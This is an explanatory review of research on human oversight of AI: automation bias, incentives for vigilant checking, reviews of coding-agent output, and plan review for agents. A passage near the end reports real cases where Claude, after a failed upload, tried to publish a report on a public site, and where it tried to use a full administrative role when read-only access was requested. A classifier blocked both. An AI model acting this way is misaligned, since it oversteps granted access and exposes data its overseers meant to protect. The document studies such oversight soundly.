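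In the model, this problem disappears when the AI is almost perfect, because people then lose little accuracy by following it. The problem is worst when the AI is good enough for people to stop checking but still makes a fair number of mistakes. It also depends on how much people can improve on the AI's recommendation through close study. If they can't improve on it, they lose nothing by skipping that study.

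Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 recruiters, whom he hired through a freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview on the basis of mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. On top of their hourly rate, recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the 32 that counted produced roughly these results:

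| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent over 50% longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a statistically significant difference, but they didn't click on significantly more of the application's contents.

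The evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI also decided better is much weaker. The gap in accuracy was about one percentage point, which could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua's other main measure combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a 10-point scale. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

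Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". But in Dell'Acqua's tables, average accuracy was slightly higher with either AI than without one.

Collins also points out that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, about 11 points more often than the recruiters who used it. They would have done better to pay less attention and accept every recommendation. He is unsure what caused the difference in effort, because the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. For example, recruiters read that the stronger AI made "a few mistakes" and that the weaker one made "some mistakes". He doubts the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic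 about the differences in time and effort.

Spending less effort and relying too heavily on the AI are therefore separate problems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. Vigilance is useful where people can find the AI's errors, but making people like these more vigilant could lead to worse decisions if they use the extra attention to overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are.

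### What it costs to pay for vigilance

An employer could try to keep workers attentive by paying them for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the argument to a wider range of payment schemes. Its model lets workers choose any level of effort, but a version with two levels is enough to explain the problem.

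A worker receives tasks with an AI system's answers, each of which is wrong with probability p. The worker can submit each answer unread or check it carefully, which catches a share h of the errors. The employer can't observe which the worker does, and pays a reward R for each correct answer.

1. A worker who submits everything unread is right whenever the AI is, and earns R × (1 − p) per task on average.
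2. A careful worker is also right when the AI errs and the worker catches it, and earns R × (1 − p + p × h).
3. Careful checking therefore raises the worker's average earnings by R × p × h per task.
4. If checking costs the worker k in time and effort, it is worthwhile only when that gain is at least k.

The reward must therefore satisfy:

**R ≥ k / (p × h)**

Halving the AI's error rate doubles the reward the employer has to offer. Because the AI gets nearly every task right, the employer also pays this reward on nearly every task, mostly for work the AI did.

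The following made-up example assumes that careful checking costs the worker $1 per task and finds 60% of errors, and that each undetected error costs the employer $10,000:

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task | Average loss that checking prevents per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17 | $16 | $600 |
| 2% | $83 | $83 | $120 |
| 0.1% | $1,667 | $1,666 | $6 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, checking still prevents damage worth six times the effort it takes. But an employer who can only reward correct answers would have to spend $1,666 to prevent $6 of damage, so no sensible employer would pay for the checking, and it doesn't get done.

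More elaborate rewards don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme that depends only on whether answers are correct and pays more for more correct answers. Such schemes include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other workers. But some of them might be much cheaper than a fixed reward. For a risk-neutral worker, the minimum payment that Yin and colleagues derive for the general case grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/p by 100 but its logarithm by only 3. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by planting errors, so that the reward for attention no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

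The size of the reward depends heavily on the model's assumption that payments can't be negative. In the example with an error rate of 0.1%, the employer could instead pay $1.67 per task and fine the worker $1,667 for every error that gets through. A careful worker would let an error through in 0.04% of tasks, so the fines would average 67 cents per task and leave $1 to cover the effort of checking. This arrangement costs the employer about a thousandth as much as the reward. Few people would take a job on these terms, and an employer might have trouble collecting the fines, but the risk of dismissal, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation can have a similar effect.

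According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer that can't motivate people to check AI might rationally adopt it more slowly, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organization that wants effort from its people is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

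Choosing a less reliable AI can make sense only in a limited range of cases, such as when the alternative is slightly more reliable. In the example, careful review of an AI with a 2% error rate leaves undetected errors in 0.8% of tasks. If the error rate falls to 1% and people then stop checking, that share rises to 1%. But an AI with an error rate of 0.1% and no review causes average losses of $10 per task, compared with $80 for the carefully reviewed AI, not counting reviewers' pay.

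Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI with an overall error rate of 2% makes all its errors in one recognizable fifth of its work. The error rate there is 10%, so a $17 reward is enough to motivate checking those tasks, compared with $83 if the errors could turn up anywhere. Reviewers would also find errors more often in the work they check, which should help them stay attentive.

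### Expert reviewers with something at stake

Few people in these experiments faced serious consequences for mistakes. An engineer who approves a faulty change to a payment system may have to repair it and explain it to colleagues. In the contracting model, such consequences work like a fine, so engineers can still have an incentive to check even when errors are rare. Engineers also have more to go on than people searching for a tool in a photograph, because they know what a normal change to their system looks like and can run the code or its tests.

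But experts doing high-stakes work still seem more likely to miss a problem when such problems are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that experts missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was much more common. The experts may have been readier to call an image suspicious in the second setting if a false alarm there wouldn't bring a healthy patient back for more tests.

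Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that the researchers specially chose these cases, so the 30% doesn't measure the hospital's usual performance. It suggests that rarity could account for roughly half of the cancers that screening misses. It also argues that people have little voluntary control over this effect, even when they know how important the target is. If so, a reviewer who cares about the result may try harder and still stop looking too early.

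Complacency affects experts too. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experienced people as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

The recruiters' results are more mixed. Those with more hiring experience gained about 3 percentage points of accuracy from the weaker AI, while the less experienced gained almost nothing. But with the perfect AI, the less experienced recruiters gained about 17 points and the more experienced only 11, because the more experienced overruled it more often. The groups were small, so the exact differences may not hold up. The results fit the idea that experts are slower to defer to an AI, which makes them more accurate when they have knowledge the AI lacks but less accurate otherwise.

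The evidence is less direct for engineers who review changes to their own company's systems. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled as the load grew, even though these developers had to work with the code afterward. The company didn't test them with known errors, so we don't know whether they missed more, or how many more. The mammography study is the closest comparison because it tested experts on the same cases during real clinical work. They still missed more than twice as many cancers when cancer was rare.

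## Why attentive reviewers miss plausible errors

A rested reviewer with a short queue can study a wrong answer closely and still accept it. Sometimes the evidence against the answer is on the same screen, but the reviewer gives it too little weight. In other cases the reviewer runs several checks, but none of them could have exposed the error. Breaks and shorter shifts won't do much about either problem.

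### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists who study cockpits distinguish two mistakes people make with automated aids. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. For example, a code reviewer might overlook a security hole that the automated reviewer didn't report. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a code reviewer might merge a change because the agent recommended it, even though a failing test is visible.

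*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed instructions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

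Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six:

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

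Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, so removing it would have been a mistake. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. If they had trusted it just as much when it failed on about 20 events, it would have given them no overall benefit.

The joystick kept the students busy, so some of their omissions were probably lapses of attention. Inattention explains their errors of commission less well. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, even though each concerned a particular gauge or place on the map, and a glance there would have shown that it was wrong.

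Professional pilots make the same mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false message warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire to check, but virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. Their answers to a questionnaire afterward showed that they knew the right procedure. They said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who also tested professional pilots, describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning that people use the message instead of looking for the other signs.

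### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

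| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, radiologists performed about equally well regardless of experience. A hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that its least experienced radiologists were as good as its most experienced ones.

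The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the results don't show how well they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

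In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

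Each of these groups contributed only 30 readings, so the last result doesn't prove that experts are immune. A difference between the two tasks may also explain why experts did so much better with the aneurysm system. That system marked a spot on a blood vessel, so an expert could inspect it and recognize a harmless variation in anatomy. A BI-RADS category is a judgment about the whole image, and a wrong one doesn't direct the radiologist to a specific spot. Reviewing an agent's code is usually more like reading the mammograms, because the agent reports that the work is finished without marking the line most likely to be wrong.

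### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two visibly failed the automated checks, and a comment explained why. The other two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

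Participants easily found the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same for the defects they fixed (4.30 in the first round of three tasks) as for those they missed (4.12), so a manager can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

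Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked works somewhat better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people use rating scales differently, so it is more informative to compare a rating with the same person's other ratings than with a colleague's.

Most participants did check. By coding their messages, tests and edits, Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

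| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.

Participants who had evidence that revealed the defect recognized it 30 times out of 35. But about four-fifths of the misses happened without any such evidence. In 23 of these cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In six others there was no extra checking, and in five the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one. If everyone with revealing evidence had recognized and fixed the defect, participants would have fixed 37 of the 71, or 52%. If everyone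 had produced such evidence and then done as well with it as those 35 did, they would have fixed about 74%.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six participants.

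The 39% depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose, since success ranged from 1 in 12 on one task to 9 in 12 on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve as much effort. But two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a good agent would.

### What a passing test can rule out

The task with the highest success rate was a billing function. It had to add up a gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds like cancellations. In simplified form, the code might look like this:

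```python
def balance(entries):
    total = 0
    for kind, amount in entries:
        if kind == "approved":
            total += amount
        elif kind in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
            continue
    return total
```

The word "continue" makes the code skip refunds. But the code looks plausible because it mentions all three kinds of entry, so someone who skims it could think the agent has dealt with refunds.

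Suppose a reviewer tries four examples:

| Entries | Correct total | The code's total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 | No |
| $50 approved, $30 approved | $80 | $80 | No |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 | No |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 | Yes |

A reviewer who works through three examples and stops has three correct results, including one for an unusual kind of charge. But none of the examples involves a refund, so the results would be correct even if the code mishandled refunds.

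Probability theory makes this precise. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the code contains a particular defect, and q the chance that code with this defect passes the test anyway. If correct code always passes, then after a pass:

**Chance that the defect is still there = p × q / (p × q + 1 − p)**

If p is 10%, passing a test that defective code passes only one time in five reduces the chance of a defect to about 2%. Passing a test that defective code always passes leaves the chance at 10%, as does passing ten more like it. Each pass may still make the reviewer more confident, even though it adds no evidence about refunds.

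Generic tests still help catch other errors. In the experiment, two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, and the supplied checks caught half of those, so half of the solutions that passed at first were still wrong. The checks caught the obvious failures, and the errors that remained were the ones people found hardest to see.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's description of its own work. A message saying that the function "handles approved, refunded and cancelled charges" is evidence only if the agent is less likely to write it when the code is wrong. Language models can describe a mistake as fluently as a correct solution, and when they do, the description is no better evidence than the first three examples. Their fluency plausibly also makes people more inclined to accept errors, but *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that tested this directly.

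### Shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most used agents daily. They set limits for the agent beforehand, worked out plans with it, and then relied mostly on reviewing the finished code. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

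Developers found the code difficult to review because they hadn't written it. One developer who wanted only to change a font size spent a good while working out how the code was organized. Corrections created more work because an agent that fixes one problem may also change something elsewhere, so the developer has to read everything again.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts, and the billing function shows how each could fail:

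- They assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. A plan can correctly include subtracting refunds even if the code doesn't.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The supplied tests may not include a refund.
- They skimmed change summaries, function names and the agent's stated reasons. In this case a skim finds the word "refunded" where it belongs.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. A developer who has never worked on billing may not realize how a refund differs from a cancellation.

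One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Although he reviewed every line, he said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. This is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If an unclear requirement misleads both of them, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. In the used-car experiment, people similarly followed matching suggestions more often, although these were no more accurate.

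Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the developers adjusted them to the stakes. Some read every line of code meant for a larger system but let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews don't measure how many errors each shortcut lets through. The findings are also limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and because agents have taken on longer tasks since 2025.

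One developer suggested going further and having people take full responsibility for the tests and never read the code. This could work for the billing function if somebody thought to test a refund. But the reviewer would still have to think of what could go wrong, while reviewing the tests instead of the code.

### Telling people to verify

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried this in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told some students that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, told others that they *must*, and told a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with each of the aid's instructions.

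Students who were told only that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to verify followed 3.31, not a significant improvement. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, or 43%, which was significantly better. Nothing reduced errors of omission. The "Verify" prompt and the second person had no measurable effect on either kind of error, though the second person was also busy with multiplication problems.

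These results give some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness reduced errors of commission by about a third, but students who had been warned still followed two out of every five wrong instructions.

### Explanations

If reviewers lack evidence, the AI could supply it by explaining its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online participants, some of whom failed the screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, which left room for each to correct the other.

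The AI's advice made people more accurate. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation, which highlighted words that had influenced the AI's answer, made no significant difference (88%). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

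Explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes themselves and had learned to be wary.

The LSAT questions are the closest to a language model defending a mistake. A researcher wrote short arguments for the wrong options in the same tone as the explanations for the right ones. People were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a well-written argument for it. Participants also liked explanations more than their results justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence,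 but the first group wasn't significantly more accurate.

An explanation could still help if it made an error easier to find. A paragraph on why the billing function is correct gives a reviewer nothing to test, but a list of sample entries, including a refund, with the resulting totals lets them see the wrong total in seconds. Bansal and colleagues tested highlights and written arguments, but not explanations like this list.

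### Making people think first

A different approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing, because they push people to think before quickly accepting an answer. In their experiment, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

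Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. For the rest, the experimenters used one of three forms of forcing: participants had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Others had no AI. The figures below are for choosing the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
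| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. Even with forcing, people did much worse on those questions than people who had never seen the AI's suggestion.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a command that might delete a database, but not with most routine suggestions.

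The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. A 30-second wait on each of 50 permission prompts would add 25 minutes. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, and they generally liked and trusted the AI less in the conditions where they were better at resisting its mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If a company made such measures optional, the reviewers who need them most might turn them off.

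A reviewer can't write a whole pull request before reading the agent's version, but before opening the code they could write down one example that is likely to go wrong and its correct result. For the billing function, that might be a $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should total zero. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this, and neither the experiment on explanations nor the one on forcing used an AI system that generates text or code, as agents do. Still, writing an example first addresses the stage at which most of the programmers' reviews failed.

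Those programmers got better at choosing checks after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the required checks, but more of their checks revealed the defect, and they recognized it more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone saw the results, leaving no comparison group. One participant also said the results had made him suspect a trap.

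Writing an example first takes time away from other reviews. If a reviewer normally spends six minutes on an item and writing the example adds two, they can examine 7.5 items an hour instead of 10. When there is more work than they can get through, the extra step catches more errors overall only if it raises their detection rate by more than a third, such as from 39% to above 52%.

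## Reviewing a plan before it is carried out

A reviewer without time to read everything an agent does can read its plan instead. If an agent needs 60 commands to finish a task, approving them one by one at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, spread over the whole run. Reading a six-step plan carefully might take five minutes, so the same person could review four times as many tasks. Mistakes in a plan are also easy to fix, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

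Anthropic added a plan mode to Claude Code because users sometimes ignore repeated prompts. A plan lets users judge the overall strategy, where Anthropic finds they most want a say, and they can still intervene while the agent works. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent with editable plans, suggests that people who help write a plan may be able to monitor the agent less closely afterward. This is only a hypothesis, and monitoring less closely is risky if the agent departs from the plan.

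A plan review can catch only the errors that are visible in the plan. If 40% of the errors an agent will make are visible in the plan and the reviewer notices half of those, the review catches 20%. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 60% that aren't visible.

### What a rejected plan means

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Users can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, each requiring a security decision, so it makes sense that they give each one less thought than a plan.

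But the gap doesn't show that people are better at finding errors in plans, because Anthropic doesn't report how many plans and commands deserved rejection. The two rates also apply to very different numbers of decisions. At these rates, a user who reviews one plan and 50 permission prompts for a task would reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.5 prompts, so most rejections would still happen during the run rather than before it.

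People may also reject a plan with no mistakes, either because they have changed their minds or because the plan reminds them of something they forgot to ask for. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people use a Microsoft spreadsheet agent for two tasks, one with a plan mode and one without. Ten of the 24 changed the first plan they saw. The tasks were open-ended, such as setting up a personal budget or choosing a movie from a dataset, so many of these changes were probably matters of taste.

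Participants also added few requirements after seeing the plan. These made up 7% of their new requirements, compared with 37% that came from answering the agent's questions before it wrote the plan. With plan mode, participants made fewer new requests after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, but their finished spreadsheets were much the same as without it. Planning seems to have helped them say earlier what they wanted, which is useful but different from catching errors.

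### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

People may also review plans more closely because plans contain the decisions they care about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

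On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. By reading a plan, users can therefore learn mainly about the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made. A short plan leaves out most of Claude's execution decisions.

Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, twice as many as when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. Users who made few of the planning decisions therefore had more actions to check.

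Expertise made a difference too. The study rated how well users seemed to know the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. A session counted as a "verified success" if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above did so in 28–33%.

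Most of the gain in success came between novice and intermediate users, so someone reviewing a plan may need only a working knowledge of the subject. But Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it and what they asked it to verify. It also judged success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The study doesn't measure how many errors users found in plans.

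### Convincing plans that fail

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review more directly. The researchers gave 248 online participants an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, which planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. They graded three of its plans as flawed and three as correct. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action during the run, some could do both, and some neither.

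Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Only 3% to 27% said they didn't trust the flawed plans, depending on the task and group, while 75% to 97% said they trusted the correct ones. Overall they were right about half the time, which is the score someone would get by trusting all six plans. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve their score.

These figures overstate how gullible people were, because the researchers graded the plan's text rather than its result. Although the plan for paying the credit card bill was flawed, the agent paid it correctly in 78% of cases even when nobody could intervene, so trusting that plan was reasonable.

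The currency task is clearer evidence. The plan put its two required transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule to participants who could edit the plan. The unedited plan failed every time, yet at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it.

Editing repaired the currency plan for a few people, but it damaged some good plans. The table compares participants who could edit the plan with those who couldn't, in the groups where nobody could intervene during the run:

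| Task | Quality of the original plan (1–5) | Average quality when people could edit | Success without editing | Success with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| TV repair | 3 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Across all groups, only the differences in success on the currency and alarm tasks were statistically significant.

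No plan review could have caught the mistake in the Japan trip task, because the plan was correct and the agent usually went wrong later, when it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, the success rate rose to only 22% or 23%, so most of them still missed the mistake.

The final plan received the top grade in 717 cases, but 235 of those runs still failed, nearly always because the agent got a detail wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. The experiment had about 700 failures, so at least three in ten would have happened even with perfect plan review. These rates don't carry over to an engineer using a recent coding agent, because current agents are much more capable and the participants earned only five pence for each good plan or correct result. But the errors a better agent still makes aren't necessarily easier to see in the plan.

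Software could push people to question a plan before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, others had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and the rest did both or neither.

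People who identified an assumption accepted flawed work least often. The difference was statistically significant compared with the what-if question, but not compared with no question. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and people, identifying an assumption was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. These results are weak support for adding such questions to every plan.

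### A plan for a database migration

A database migration moves data into a new structure. Suppose an online shop stores one phone number per customer and wants to allow several. Its coding agent proposes this plan:

1. Back up the customer table.
2. Create a new table for phone numbers.
3. Copy every existing phone number into it.
4. Check that both places contain the same number of entries.
5. Switch the website to the new table.
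6. Delete the old phone number column.

A reviewer can see within a minute that the plan affects customers' phone numbers and the website, but not orders or payments. The steps are also in a sensible sequence, with the backup before any changes and the check before the switch.

Only step 6, which deletes the column, is hard to undo. The backup won't include any number that a customer adds or changes after step 1, so it protects the shop less than it seems to. A careful reviewer would therefore cross out step 6 and delete the column a few weeks later, once the new table has proved reliable. Someone who saw the same deletion as the 55th permission prompt of the afternoon would be less likely to think of this.

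But the reviewer could approve the improved plan and still miss these problems:

| Problem | What the plan shows | Check during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery program also reads the old column, to text customers when a driver is near | Nothing, because the agent assumes that only the website uses it | Search all the shop's programs for uses of the column before step 5 |
| The disk fills up during the backup, and the agent continues without a complete copy | "Back up the customer table" | Restore the backup to a test database, and stop if this fails |
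| The new table treats phone numbers as ordinary numbers, so 020 7946 0123 becomes 2079460123 | "Copy every existing phone number" | Compare the phone numbers themselves, not just how many there are |

The plan's false assumption concerns the delivery program. A colleague in the warehouse might spot it at once, but the agent can't list a program it doesn't know about. *Plan Mode Is A Trap* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that plan mode was supposed to bring out this kind of local knowledge, such as who will use the software and which parts tend to break. In the 10 to 15 interviews its author had witnessed, people often fixated on the choice of technologies instead.

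A direct question may work better than a longer plan. Participants in the spreadsheet study answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. If the shop's agent asks whether anything besides the website uses the column, the reviewer at least has a reason to find out.

Because the backup is incomplete, the AI departs from the plan. Anthropic describes two real cases from its own use of Claude Code. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A plan to "upload the report" or "set up billing access" would have looked harmless. The automated classifier stopped both actions.

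An agent should therefore pause when a step fails or when it needs access that the plan didn't mention. Asking it for a new plan isn't enough. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework that scores plans separately from their execution, describes a system whose tools had failed and whose "updated" plan was identical to the old one.

The damaged phone numbers are a flaw in execution. Step 4 wouldn't expose them, because there would still be 40,000 entries. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a similar error by an agent that was supposed to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones. The error was hard to notice in the final output, but a record of the workflow showed that the two steps weren't connected.

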